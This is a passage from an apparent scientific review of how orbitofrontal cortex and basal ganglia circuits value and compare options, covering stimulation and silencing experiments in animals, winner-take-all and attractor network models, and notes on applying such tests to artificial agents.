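The second experiment is more convincing because it tested a prediction made in advance. The prediction relies on range adaptation, in which offer-value cells rescale their firing to the range of values on offer. If A's values span a wide range and B's a narrow one, an extra spike in an A cell stands for more value than an extra spike in a B cell. The same current should therefore add more value to A, and the monkey should choose A more often.

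Let δr be the extra firing that the current causes and Δr the full span of firing rates, and let ΔVA and ΔVB be the two value ranges in drops of B. The current then adds

δVA = (δr/Δr) ΔVA and δVB = (δr/Δr) ΔVB

One drop of A, with its boost, must equal the new ρ drops of B with theirs, so ρ changes by

δρ = (δr/Δr) (ΔVA − ΔVB)

Suppose one drop of A is worth three drops of B (ρ = 3), and A comes in amounts of 0 to 4 drops and B in amounts of 0 to 6. Measured in drops of B, the value ranges are 12 for A and 6 for B. If the current raises firing by a tenth of its range, it adds 1.2 to the value of A and 0.6 to the value of B. One drop of A is then worth 4.2, and the monkey needs 3.6 drops of B to match it because the current adds the other 0.6, so ρ rises from 3 to 3.6. If the ranges are 6 for A and 12 for B instead, the same current lowers ρ to 2.4.

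Ballesta and colleagues ran 97 sessions with two monkeys, applying 50 µA for the full second that both offers were on the screen. The shift in ρ correlated with the difference in ranges at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference in ranges accounts for about 28% and 8% of the variation in the shift between sessions. Some scatter is inevitable because the current does not excite the same number of cells every time. The steepness η did not change systematically.

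The juice with the larger range was also often the one the monkey chose more in that session, so a monkey confused by the current might have shown the predicted bias just by falling back on its usual choice. Ballesta and colleagues checked this in 31 sessions in which choices were split almost evenly, and the correlation was if anything stronger. They also ran 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the amounts on offer, and the bias typically moved with the ranges. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the chosen value is higher.

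The bias suggests that the current influenced choices through offer-value cells. Exciting chosen-juice or chosen-value cells should not favour the juice with the wider value range, because chosen-juice cells do not adapt to the range and chosen-value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice it belongs to. About three offer-value cells fire more as value rises for every one that fires less, and the experiment depended on this imbalance. With equal numbers, the effects of the current would have cancelled. The same could happen in an artificial network if a researcher raised the activity of every value-related unit without checking whether that activity rises or falls with value.

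### Shifted values and damaged comparison

The choice function from the first section makes different predictions for the two kinds of interference. If an intervention changes the value of one juice relative to the other, ρ shifts. If it damages the comparison but leaves the values alone, η falls. Starting from ρ = 3 and η = 4, the monkey would choose B this often:

| Offer | No interference | A worth more (ρ = 3.6, η = 4) | Comparison damaged (ρ = 3, η = 2) |
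|---|---|---|---|
| 1A:2B | 16% | 9% | 31% |
| 1A:3B | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 1A:4B | 76% | 60% | 64% |
| 1A:6B | 94% | 89% | 80% |

An experimenter who tested only the offer 1A:4B would see choices of B fall to about 60% whether A had gained value or the comparison had been damaged. The offer 1A:2B distinguishes these cases, because choices of B fall in the first and rise in the second.

But η can also fall when the comparison is undamaged. Random noise in the values would lower it, and so would difficulty carrying out the movement. A constant increase in both values can lower η too, flattening the choice curve without changing how the comparison works. For example, if a current adds 1 to both values, the values of A and B at 1A:2B rise from 3 and 2 to 4 and 3, and the monkey chooses B on 24% of trials instead of 16%. At 1A:4B, it chooses B on 71% instead of 76%.

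Ballesta and colleagues tried to rule out these alternatives in their 2022 study, which used the sequential task again but with a current of only 5 to 15 µA. The monkey must value both offers, but it cannot compare them until it has seen the second. Stimulation during either offer should therefore make choices less consistent if it adds noise to the values, but only stimulation during the second offer should do so if it disrupts the comparison.

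Current lowered η when delivered during the second offer (42 sessions) but not during the first (49 sessions). Neither condition substantially changed ρ. The only sign of a change in the preference for one position in the sequence was a marginal effect of current during the first offer. The monkeys responded as quickly as before, and they did not make more errors, such as looking away early, or rely more on habits, such as choosing one side or repeating the last choice. Because the monkey OFC carries no signals about movement, and such a weak current is unlikely to reach other areas, Ballesta and colleagues conclude that OFC neurons take part in comparing values.

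The two studies together give this pattern for the sequential task:

| Current | Bias against the stimulated offer | Bias towards the juice with the larger range | Less consistent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 µA | no clear effect | no | yes, during the second offer |
| 25 µA | no | weak | no |
| 50 µA | yes | yes | no |
| 100 µA or more | yes | no | yes, during the second offer |

The last column is strange because a very weak current disrupts the comparison, a current several times stronger does not, and an even stronger one does, though less than the weakest. Ballesta and colleagues suggest that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons, which are smaller and easier to trigger, and that this upsets the balance between excitation and inhibition on which comparison may depend. They call this speculation, and nobody has yet recorded which cells respond at each current.

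A referee of the 2020 paper thought that the bias from strong stimulation was evidence against the OFC comparing the offers. If the OFC compared them during the second offer, it would also have to hold the value of the first. The current should then disturb both values, and much of the bias should cancel. Yet stimulation during the second offer produced about as strong a bias as stimulation during the first. Ballesta and colleagues replied that offer-value cells do not keep firing for an offer after it is gone. Instead, the first value seems to set the starting activity of the chosen-juice cells, so the current need not affect the two values equally.

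That answer is consistent with the recordings, but it complicates the 2022 result. If the starting activity of chosen-juice cells stores the value of the first offer, a current during the second offer could disrupt that memory as well as the comparison, and either disruption would make choices less consistent in the same way. A disrupted memory could be called a noisy input or a noisy comparison, depending partly on how the terms are defined.

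### Silencing the OFC in monkeys and mice

Setogawa and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into area 13 on both sides of the brain in two monkeys. The monkeys chose between bars whose brightness showed the amount of juice and whose length showed how many trials of work it required. When the two values were close, both monkeys chose the worse option more often than they did after salt water injections. They also took longer to choose, especially on those trials.

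This pattern is evidence against general confusion. A monkey that ignored the offers on a fifth of trials would get a tenth of even the easiest choices wrong, but would do barely worse on the hardest, where it was already close to guessing. The result doesn't show whether valuation or comparison failed, because the drug keeps part of the OFC switched off during both.

Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the lateral orbital area of mice by using light to excite inhibitory neurons there. This area is anatomically similar to the OFC of monkeys. η fell in all seven mice. The relative value ρ also became erratic, higher than normal in some sessions and lower in others. The light had no such effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein.

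A low η could produce much of the erratic variation in ρ after silencing, even without a change in the values themselves, because a bias shifts the fitted ρ more when choices depend less on the amounts offered. If a small bias towards B adds 0.5 to the expression η(log(qB/qA) − log ρ) in the choice function, the fitted ρ becomes 3 × exp(−0.5/η). With η = 4 it falls from 3 to 2.65, but with η = 1 it falls to 1.82. An equal bias towards A would raise it to 3.40 with η = 4 and to 4.95 with η = 1.

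With the region silenced, the mice also fell back on habits such as repeating the last choice or licking on one side, so they seem to have changed how they chose. Ballesta and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the mouse result shows that the region matters for the choice, but not whether it matters for valuation, comparison or both. An artificial agent might also switch to a simpler rule when a researcher removes part of it, and its choices could then reveal little about how the intact agent chooses.

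### Rats that choose normally without it

The strongest evidence against a necessary role comes from rats. In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) trained rats on a version of the juice-choice task and silenced the lateral OFC with light. The rats traded quality against quantity much as monkeys do, and silencing did not affect their choices.

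Failed silencing is unlikely to explain this null result, because the same silencing disrupted another behaviour in which the OFC has a well-established role. Animals normally respond less to a signal for food once the food has lost its appeal, but the silenced rats did not adjust their responses properly. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, then silenced the medial OFC, again without affecting choices. This silencing did disrupt the same rats' performance in a task that demands more and more work for each successive reward.

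In later experiments, silencing the OFC did affect choice under some conditions. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, changed how much rats wanted a food by letting them eat their fill of it. Rats normally changed their choices at once, but silencing the OFC disrupted their behaviour after the food's value changed. Gardner (2020) offered rats new pairs of goods. The rats had some difficulty settling on a preference at first, and silencing the lateral OFC increased that difficulty, although they could still make familiar choices with the area silenced.

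Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) conclude that value signals in rat OFC drive learning rather than choice. An animal can use a signal of expected reward in two ways. Before choosing, it can compare the rewards it expects from its options. Afterwards, it can learn by comparing the reward it expected with the one it got. An animal that expected 3 drops and received 5 should expect more next time. If the signal is used only for learning, disturbing it during a choice should not affect that choice, but disturbing it when the reward arrives should affect later choices.

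This is perhaps the most important alternative for artificial agents, because the training procedure may be the only thing that uses an agent's value predictions. Ablating them after training would then not affect its choices. If the agent keeps adapting through its hidden state from one trial to the next, the test must run over more trials, since the damage might show only in later choices.

### Species, training and task

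Monkeys and rodents may choose differently. Kuwabara and colleagues found that neurons in mice represent offers by position (left or right), while those in monkeys represent them by type of juice. But a difference between monkeys and rodents cannot fully explain the results, because silencing disrupted choices in mice but not in rats, even though both groups of researchers had adapted the same monkey task.

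Training could explain more. If the OFC is needed mainly to set up or revise preferences, an animal that has made the same choice thousands of times could do without it. The monkeys in the stimulation studies worked with many pairs of juices, and their ranges changed between sessions, so they may have been revising their preferences constantly. This explanation does not fit the mice well, because they chose between water and sugar water over many sessions, which should have become routine, and silencing still disrupted their choices.

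Kuwabara and colleagues suggest that seemingly minor differences in the task could lead animals to use different decision mechanisms. They also object that several of the rodent experiments that cast doubt on value signals did not require the animals to trade one quality of a reward against another. The rats in the 2017 study did make such trades, so the objection does not apply to them.

Some of the disagreement is about what the methods can show. Stimulation can show that a region influences choices, but not that choices depend on it. Silencing tests whether the animal can make the choices without the region, but another region may take over. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists other areas with signals of subjective value, including the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the striatum, where interventions also affect decisions. So the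 monkey stimulation results and the rat silencing results can both be right, but the rat results are harder to reconcile with the mouse results.

Lesions leave even more time for other regions to take over. Kuwabara and colleagues cite studies that link damage or dysfunction of the human OFC to abnormal decisions. But another referee of the 2020 stimulation paper pointed to monkeys with OFC lesions that could still do some kinds of reward-guided learning. The referee took this to mean that the OFC may contribute to choices without being critical for them. Ballesta and colleagues added the references but did not think the studies were directly relevant to their question.

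There is good evidence that the OFC influences monkeys' choices, but only weak evidence that animals in general need it to choose. Who did the experiments also matters, because Padoa-Schioppa co-wrote both stimulation studies and the mouse study, while the null results in rats come from Geoffrey Schoenbaum's group. Setogawa and colleagues provide some independent support, but their experiment cannot separate valuation from comparison.

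### Predicting the error in advance

The range experiment is the best model for tests on artificial agents. Its hypothesis predicted which juice the monkey would favour, and that the preference would reverse when the ranges were reversed. A general loss of performance could not produce this pattern. An intervention on an agent should likewise produce the specific error that the hypothesis predicts, and an equally large change to randomly chosen units should not.

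A researcher can intervene more precisely in an artificial network than in a brain, because each unit can be changed separately even when units with different roles are intermingled. Suppose a researcher thinks that a pattern of activity represents the value of A, and strengthens it by the equivalent of 0.6 drops of B. If ρ was 3, one drop of A should now be worth 3.6 drops of B, and η should stay roughly the same. If the researcher instead damages the mechanism thought to compare the values, η should fall, ρ should stay near 3, and a probe should still be able to read both values.

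Even a shift in ρ of the right size could mislead, because the researcher might have strengthened the agent's tendency to pick A without changing A's value to it. Larger offers can distinguish the two effects. Two drops of A were worth 6 drops of B, so adding 0.6 to their value makes them worth 6.6, a ratio of 3.3. A stronger tendency to pick A that moves the indifference point from 3 to 3.6 for one drop would move it from 6 to 7.2 for two, so the ratio would stay at 3.6. This assumes that the agent's choices depend on the ratio of the values, as in the choice function. The researcher can check this assumption before intervening.

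## Models of how cortical neurons could compare two values

Stimulation can show that the OFC influences a choice, but not how activity in cells that each carry one value could lead to that choice. Circuit models offer possible mechanisms. In most of them, the cells for each option inhibit the cells for the other, reducing their firing until only one set is still active.

### Two units that inhibit each other

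The smallest such model has two units with activities x1 and x2 and inputs I1 and I2:

dx1/dt = −x1 + max(0, I1 − w·x2)

dx2/dt = −x2 + max(0, I2 − w·x1)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the activities change. The first term on the right makes a unit's activity decay when nothing drives it. The max function keeps the drive from going below zero, since a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. The parameter w sets how strongly each unit inhibits the other.

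With I1 = 1.0, I2 = 0.9, w = 1.5 and both units starting at zero, both activities rise at first because neither unit is active enough to stop the other from rising. After one unit of time they stand at 0.41 and 0.28. Unit 1 now inhibits unit 2 more than unit 2 inhibits unit 1, so the gap between them grows and unit 2 starts to fall. Once x1 passes 0.6, the inhibition on unit 2 (1.5 × 0.6) cancels its whole input, and the pair settles at (1.0, 0). This is a winner-take-all competition, which ends with one option's signal high and the others suppressed.

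This tiny network contains all three OFC signals. Its inputs carry the offer values. Only one unit stays active, and its activity equals the chosen value, while its identity gives the chosen good.

With w = 0.5 and the same inputs, the network settles at (0.73, 0.53). The gap between the units doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but both stay active, so neither wins. Even this weak inhibition would silence unit 2 if its input were below 0.5, so a researcher who tried only easy choices could mistake the network for winner-take-all.

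Strong inhibition has a drawback, which is that the weaker option can win from another starting point. While both units receive a positive drive, the gap g = x1 − x2 changes at the rate

(w − 1)g + I1 − I2

With w = 1.5 this is 0.5g + 0.1, which is negative when g is below −0.2, so unit 2 wins if it starts more than 0.2 ahead. For example, a network that starts at (0, 0.3) settles at (0, 0.9). The winning unit's activity still equals the chosen value, which is now the smaller offer value. With w = 3, unit 2 wins if it starts more than 0.05 ahead.

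The head start that unit 2 needs also grows with the difference between the inputs, so leftover activity should sway close choices but rarely easy ones. This is consistent with the finding that the firing of chosen-juice cells before the offers correlates with choices between nearly equal offers. The finding is only weak support for this model, though, because many other models would also let a small bias decide a close choice.

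### A model with spiking neurons

Most cortical neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, so excitatory cells for one option can suppress those for the other only through inhibitory cells. *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (Wang, 2002) simulated a network with this arrangement for a perceptual task in which a monkey judges whether a noisy cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Unlike an economic choice, this task has a correct answer, and the experimenter sets its difficulty through the coherence, the percentage of dots that move together.

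The network has two groups of excitatory cells, one per direction. Cells within a group excite one another, and both groups excite a shared pool of inhibitory cells, which inhibits both groups in return. When one group starts to fire more than the other, the inhibition of both groups rises, but the leading group's own excitation sustains its firing while the other group's firing falls. The winning group ends up at about 20 spikes per second and the losing group at about 3. The two possible outcomes, one for each winning group, are attractors, which are states the network returns to after a small disturbance. The winning group therefore keeps firing after the dots disappear, and this activity stores the decision.

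At zero coherence the network still reached a decision, and over 1,000 simulated trials it chose each direction about equally often. This randomness came mainly from random background input from the rest of the brain, which was far stronger than the dot stimulus. When Wang removed the fluctuations from the stimulus, performance hardly changed.

The simulation matched several features of monkeys' neurons and behaviour. Activity ramped up faster when the motion was clearer, and decisions took about 200 milliseconds at high coherence and 800 at low coherence. Such slow decisions are hard to get from fast components. Wang gives the effective time constant of a network with self-excitation as

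τeff = τsyn / (1 − wsyn)

where τsyn is the time constant of the connections between cells and wsyn the strength of the self-excitation. Connections that fade over 100 milliseconds, with a strength of 0.95, let the network add up evidence over about 2 seconds. The same thing happens in the two-unit model when w is close to 1, because the gap then grows at a nearly constant rate set by I1 − I2. When Wang gave the excitatory connections only fast receptors, which act for less than 5 milliseconds, the network latched onto one option almost at once. *A recurrent network mechanism of time integration in perceptual decisions* (2006) reduces the spiking model to two variables and reaches the same conclusion about slow receptors.

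The strength of the self-excitation also has to be about right. With weaker connections, the network added up evidence for only 200 to 300 milliseconds, did not separate the two groups at low coherence, and retained no memory of the stimulus after it ended. With slightly stronger connections, it reached a decision too soon, and its accuracy at 6.4% coherence fell from 72% to 60%.

One of Wang's robustness checks matters more for juice than for dots. He weakened the self-excitation of group B by a few percent and measured how often the network chose A at zero coherence:

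| Weakening of group B | Choices of A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 2% | 62% |
| 4% | 70% |
| 5% | 74% |

This is clearly a bias in the dot task, but in an economic choice it would look like a preference for A, because there is no correct answer to reveal the imbalance. The earlier test with larger offers could help, since an imbalance in the competition doesn't necessarily grow with the amount of juice, as a real difference in value does.

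When monkeys misjudged strongly coherent motion, their neurons signalled the choice much more weakly than on correct trials. The model showed the same effect, but it was smaller. Wang did not try to reproduce the full distributions of reaction times.

### Adapting the model to juice choices

Rustichini and Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *A neuro-computational model of economic decisions*, adapted Wang's network to the OFC. Offer-value cells supply the input, and the two competing excitatory groups correspond to chosen-juice cells, one group per juice. The inhibitory pool's activity closely resembled that of the third group, the chosen-value cells. The model also reproduced several of the phenomena that Padoa-Schioppa had linked to variable choices. In an abstract for an earlier version, *A Neuronal Theory of the Decision Process*, they stress that the model has no "as if" components, which sets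 it apart from the neoclassical economists' account of choice.

The two-unit model shows one way that inhibitory cells could carry the chosen value without being designed to. If a third unit sums the activity of the other two, much as a shared inhibitory pool would, the sum after a winner-take-all competition is 1.0, the chosen value, because the loser is at zero. With w = 0.5, the sum is 1.27, which is the total value of the offers (1.9) divided by 1.5. Whether the third unit follows the chosen value or the total value depends only on how strongly the other two units inhibit each other.

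Hunt argues in *What are the neural origins of choice variability?* that some decision variables may emerge from competition in a network, rather than being features of the environment that neurons encode. If so, a chosen-value signal is better evidence of competition than it first appears, but it may have no separate function. In an artificial network, a researcher could remove the cross-inhibition and see whether a chosen-value unit becomes a total-value unit.

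The 2015 model had no cells with negative tuning, although many OFC cells fire less as a value rises, and it did not capture the effect of baseline activity, the firing that precedes the offers. The missing cells matter because a negatively tuned cell that excited the group for its own juice would favor that juice more as its value fell. The brain would have to connect such cells differently, for example through inhibitory neurons or by having them excite the group for the other juice.

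Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2025), in *A Neural Circuit Framework for Economic Choice*, list the lack of negative tuning among the older model's limitations. They also question its strict division of cells, in which offer-value and chosen-juice cells are all excitatory and chosen-value cells are all inhibitory. In a network trained on the task, both excitatory and inhibitory units carried the decision variables. Two of the three researchers built the models they are correcting, which gives their criticism some weight.

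A shared pool of inhibitory neurons should respond similarly whichever option wins, but recordings from frontal and parietal cortex show that inhibitory neurons can be as selective for the choice as excitatory ones. *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* therefore proposes a different circuit, in which each option has its own inhibitory unit and a second unit that can switch off that inhibition. While these second units are inactive, each option's activity rises with its own value and falls with the value of the alternative, and no winner emerges. When an outside signal activates them, the circuit becomes winner-take-all. A network could therefore fail a test for competition because the researcher ran the test before the network had to make a decision.

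### Which cells inhibit which

A model can place the inhibition among the offer-value cells or at a later stage, and the two arrangements predict different recordings. If the offer-value cells inhibited one another, a better grape juice offer would lower the response of the cells for apple juice. If the inhibition acts on the chosen-juice cells, the response of each offer-value cell can be independent of the other offer, as the menu experiments suggest it is.

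Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Economic Decisions through Circuit Inhibition*, tested these ideas with offers that monkeys saw one after the other. They found that similar groups of cells take part whether the offers arrive together or in sequence, and that the cells stay tied to particular juices. Their data did not support mutual inhibition between offer values, and they argue that differences in value ranges had misled earlier researchers into seeing it. They propose "circuit inhibition", in which the value of each offer indirectly inhibits the cells that represent choosing the other juice. A valuable drop of apple juice would suppress the chosen-juice cells for grape but not the offer-value cells for grape.

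This fits the later finding by Shi and colleagues that a valuable first offer suppresses the chosen-juice cells for the second offer. Both results come from the same laboratory and are patterns in firing rates. To show that the inhibition follows this route, researchers would need to know which cells connect to which, or silence the inhibitory cells in between.

### The time course of a comparison

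Competition takes time, and the order in which signals appear can reveal it. The two-unit model makes this concrete. Keep I1 at 1.0 and w at 1.5, and compare a hard choice (I2 = 0.9) with an easy one (I2 = 0.5) by adding up the activity of both units:

| Time | Sum, hard choice | Sum, easy choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 2.3 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| end | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Early on, the sum is higher for the hard choice because its offers are worth more in total (1.9 against 1.5). Later, the sum is higher for the easy choice because its competition is nearly over while the hard one is still going on. So the overall activity first reflects the total value and then the difference between the values, although no unit computes either quantity separately.

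Hunt, Kolling and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanisms underlying cortical activity during value-guided choice*, worked out the characteristic signals that a biologically realistic network produces over time as it turns values into a choice. They then used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that large numbers of active neurons create outside the head, to look for these signals in people. Signals from parietal and prefrontal cortex closely matched the predictions.

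This is a stricter test than checking whether activity correlates with value, because attention or arousal that only rose with total value would not produce the later switch. However, the method blends the activity of many cells, so it can show that the combined activity changed as though one group had suppressed another, but not that this suppression occurred.

A researcher can record the sum and the separate units at every step in an artificial network that runs over several time steps. The prediction is weaker for a network that processes its input in a single pass, because without loops it cannot settle into an attractor in that pass, though it can still subtract one value from another.

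### One pool of neurons that follows attention

A rival account, based on theories of how animals forage, has a single pool of neurons instead of two competing ones. Foraging animals usually meet prey one at a time and decide whether to take it or move on. On this account, an animal choosing between two juices also considers them one at a time. It attends to one offer, and the neurons signal that offer's value relative to the value of rejecting it. If this value crosses a threshold, the animal accepts the offer. Otherwise, it shifts its attention to the next offer, and the same neurons signal that offer's value.

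Supporters of this account object that separate pools would be wasteful and difficult to wire. Each option would need its own neurons to compute its value, and these would need precise connections to the neurons for every other option. A shopper choosing among thirty kinds of cereal would need thirty pools, and a new brand would need another. A single pool avoids this, but the rest of the brain then needs information about which option the pool currently represents. Comparison is also slower with a single pool, and the animal must remember the value of the offer it isn't attending to.

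In 2016, Rich and Wallis found that groups of OFC neurons alternated during a choice between signalling one option and signalling the other. Other recordings, in several brain regions, found that neurons that fired more for a valuable first offer tended to fire more for a valuable second one. Separate pools for each option should not behave like this. But if the brain assigned the options to the pools differently from trial to trial, averaging over trials could make two pools look like one. Supporters of the single-pool view acknowledge that the evidence isn't decisive.

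The juice recordings partly support both sides. In the sequential trials of Shi and colleagues, the offer-value cells stayed tied to one juice, which is hard to reconcile with a single pool. But the chosen-value cells switched from offer to offer, much as the attention account predicts. Studies that label the offers only as first and second, or left and right, could easily miss cells tied to a particular juice.

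The value-difference signals that Setogawa and colleagues found are consistent with both models. Two competing pools of neurons would produce them, but so would one pool that signals the attended offer's value relative to the alternative.

Whether this account still involves a comparison depends on how the brain sets the value of rejecting an offer. Suppose A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. If the value of rejecting A is the remembered value of B, the animal accepts A because 3 is more than 2, which is a comparison spread over time. If the animal instead accepts anything above 2.5, it also picks A, but without using B's value. A trial in which B is worth 4 and the animal returns to A after seeing B would distinguish the two cases, because an animal with the fixed threshold would still take A.

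### Competition between movements

Perhaps the two options compete only once the brain has to plan a movement. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *From value to movement* (2025) describes a preprint by Oliver Gauld, Chaofei Bao, Ann Duan and colleagues in which mice chose between a guaranteed reward and a lottery. A sound first signalled how much the lottery was worth, and a puff of air on the left or right then signalled which side to choose to get it. Between the two cues, a mouse could decide on the lottery but could not yet plan a movement.

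The researchers silenced 17 regions in turn while the mice made the value choice. The largest and most consistent effects came from silencing the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area that earlier studies had linked mainly to movement. When the researchers silenced one side of this area during the value choice, the mice performed worse but did not favour either side. When they silenced one side during movement planning, the mice strongly favoured the side that the intact hemisphere controls.

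In one model of these results, the two hemispheres cooperate during the value choice and then compete in a winner-take-all process to select the movement. Consistent with this model, recordings from both hemispheres showed activity rising and falling together at first, then rising on one side as it fell on the other.

This evidence is about competition between hemispheres, so it doesn't show that competition begins only with the movement. Cells for the lottery and cells for the sure reward could still compete within each hemisphere while the two hemispheres agree. The task also gave a cue only for the lottery's value, so a mouse could have learned to take the lottery after some sounds and not others, without comparing two values each time. Varying both rewards would test this.

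### Telling the models apart

The models make different predictions about what happens when one offer, the focus of attention or the available movements change:

| Experiment | Offer values inhibit each other | Choice cells compete | One pool follows attention | Movement plans compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise B's value and record cells for A's value | they fire less | no change | the pool fires less for A once the animal has seen B | no change |
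| Shift attention from A to B | A's and B's cells stay distinct | A's and B's cells stay distinct | the same cells switch to B's value | no clear prediction |
| Withhold which movement gets which good | competition between A and B | competition between A and B | a decision to accept or reject | no competition yet |

The models can also be combined. Attention could strengthen the input to one of two competing pools of neurons, and movement plans could compete after the goods have competed. Evidence for one model at one stage therefore doesn't rule out another model at a later stage.

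Interventions would be more informative than further correlations. In a network with attractors, a brief push towards the weaker option should sometimes flip the decision if it comes early in a trial, but should have no effect later. Wang found this pattern when he reversed weak motion partway through the stimulus. Reversals changed the choices only in the first 600 to 700 milliseconds, though a very strong reversed signal could still overturn the decision after a second. In a system that added up all the evidence, a brief push would have the same effect at any time during the stimulus, and a lasting reversal would have steadily less effect the later it began, right up to the end of the stimulus.

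A researcher studying an artificial agent could also cut the cross-inhibition. In the two-unit model, setting w to zero leaves the activities at (1.0, 0.9). If a later step just picks the larger number, the choice doesn't change and the competition was unnecessary, but if that step needs one of the signals to be near zero, the agent will fail. The test is worth running because a learned competition in front of a built-in selection step may do nothing.

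A good fit to the data doesn't show that the brain uses any of these models. The 2015 model shows that three groups of cells like those in the OFC are sufficient to make choices, and the disinhibition model shows that a rather different circuit is also sufficient. Mysore and Kothari, in *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, argue that winner-take-all models are largely equivalent to models in which evidence for each option builds up to a threshold. They add that researchers know little about how neural circuits implement either kind, or which details of the models are needed to explain the data. A model is more credible when it predicts something its builders didn't already know, such as which cells are inhibitory, but even Padoa-Schioppa and Wang now find the strict version of that prediction doubtful.

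## Basal ganglia models of action selection and their tests

Mutual inhibition between the cells for different options is practical for choosing between two juices, but less so for choosing among all of an animal's possible actions, because there are many of them and the brain systems that control them are far apart. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) argued in *The Basal Ganglia* that a central switch would handle this better, and that the basal ganglia are that switch.

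### The selection problem

A selection problem arises when several systems compete for a resource that they can't all use at once. Redgrave and colleagues imagine a simple animal that can feed, drink or flee, all with the same muscles. The urgency of each behaviour, which they call its salience, depends on external factors, such as food in sight, and internal ones, such as energy reserves. The brain system for each behaviour signals that salience to the switch that selects between them, and the signal can be thought of as a bid.

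Besides picking the highest bid, the switch should let a bid that is slightly ahead win quickly and completely, and should keep the losing bids from distorting the winning movement. It also has to avoid dithering, or switching back and forth between actions. A hungry and thirsty animal that takes a few bites becomes a little less hungry than thirsty, so it goes to drink, and after a few sips it returns to the food. Positive feedback that strengthens the winning action's bid can prevent this.

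The main argument for a central switch is that it needs fewer connections. If each of n behaviours inhibits every other, the brain needs n(n − 1) connections, and adding another behaviour takes 2n more. With a central switch, each behaviour needs one connection to the switch and one back, or 2n in total. For 100 behaviours, that means 200 connections instead of 9,900. Redgrave and colleagues still expect a good deal of selection to happen outside the basal ganglia, including through mutual inhibition, and they suggest that the basal ganglia settle conflicts between systems that are far apart.

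A central switch can only compare bids that are in a common currency. That currency, salience, resembles subjective value but is not the same thing. A faint sign of a predator should interrupt a good meal, and an animal has to groom sometimes even though grooming never looks urgent. In an artificial agent, a signal that determines which action is selected might therefore differ from the agent's estimate of each action's reward.

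### From bids to released actions

Two papers turned this proposal into a working model. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* (2001) sets out the anatomy, and *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. II* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 2001) analyses and simulates the model's behaviour. Each action has a channel, which is a group of cells in every nucleus, and the channel's activity represents the action's salience.

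The output nuclei of the basal ganglia are the internal part of the globus pallidus and part of the substantia nigra. Their cells fire constantly and inhibit the brain areas that produce movement. Humphries and Gurney's *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* gives their firing rate in primates as about 60 spikes per second. In the model, an action can go ahead only when the output cells in its channel fall nearly silent, which lifts the inhibition.

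When researchers silenced the substantia nigra in rats with muscimol, the rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and biting it if they could. This supports the idea that the output nuclei act as a brake, holding back actions that a stimulus would otherwise trigger. But the nuclei could do this without comparing the actions, and the comparison could happen before signals reach them.

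In the model, two kinds of connection produce the comparison. The striatum, the largest of the nuclei, receives bids from almost the whole cortex. Some of its cells form the direct pathway and inhibit the output cells in their own channel. The subthalamic nucleus also receives the bids, but it excites the output cells in every channel. Each bid therefore lowers the output for its own action and raises the output for all the others.

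The external part of the globus pallidus, or external pallidum, controls this process. The subthalamic nucleus excites it, and it inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, so the diffuse excitation limits itself. A second group of striatal cells, which form the indirect pathway, also inhibits the external pallidum.

### A simplified version

The core of the model fits in one line:

output_i = max(0, 0.5 × (sum of bids) − bid_i)

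The sum of the bids represents the diffuse excitation, and the subtracted bid represents the focused inhibition. The model releases an action when its output is zero. For example, bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 sum to 1.1. Subtracting each bid from half that sum, and setting negative results to zero, gives outputs of 0, 0.15 and 0.45, so the model releases only the first action.

If the second bid is 0.55, the outputs are 0.025, 0.075 and 0.525, and the model releases nothing, because an output is zero only if its bid is at least half of the sum, or at least as large as all the rival bids combined. This rule almost never releases two actions at once, but it often releases none. With one bid of 0.6 and nine of 0.4, the strongest bidder's output is 1.5, so the animal would be unable to act even though one bid is clearly the highest.

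### Help from the external pallidum and the cortex

Nengo, a software library for building neural models, includes the weights and thresholds of the 2001 model. Write b for a bid, T for the total activity of the subthalamic nucleus (STN) and GPe for the activity of the external pallidum. Once activity has settled, the model comes down to this:

direct_i = max(0, (1 + λ) b_i − 0.2)

indirect_i = max(0, (1 − λ) b_i − 0.2)

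STN_i = max(0, b_i − GPe_i + 0.25)

GPe_i = max(0, 0.9 T − indirect_i + 0.2)

output_i = max(0, 0.9 T − direct_i − 0.3 GPe_i + 0.2)

Here λ is the level of dopamine, normally 0.2. The striatal cells ignore bids that are too weak, while the constants 0.25 and 0.2 in the last three lines keep the other nuclei active even without any bids. With three channels and no bids, every output is about 0.17. Solving the equations for the earlier bids gives:

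| Bids | Simplified outputs | Outputs of the 2001 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.04, 0.23, 0.48 |
| 0.6, 0.55, 0.1 | 0.025, 0.075, 0.525 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.54 |
| 0.6 and nine of 0.4 | 1.5 and nine of 1.7 | 0.09 and nine of 0.28 |

In the last row, the external pallidum keeps the winner's output low even with ten competitors. As more bids arrive, the subthalamic nucleus excites the external pallidum more, and the external pallidum inhibits the subthalamic nucleus in return. Gurney and colleagues call this capacity scaling. Cutting the inhibition from the external pallidum to the subthalamic nucleus raises the winner's output in the first row from 0.04 to 0.87, so the model no longer releases any action.

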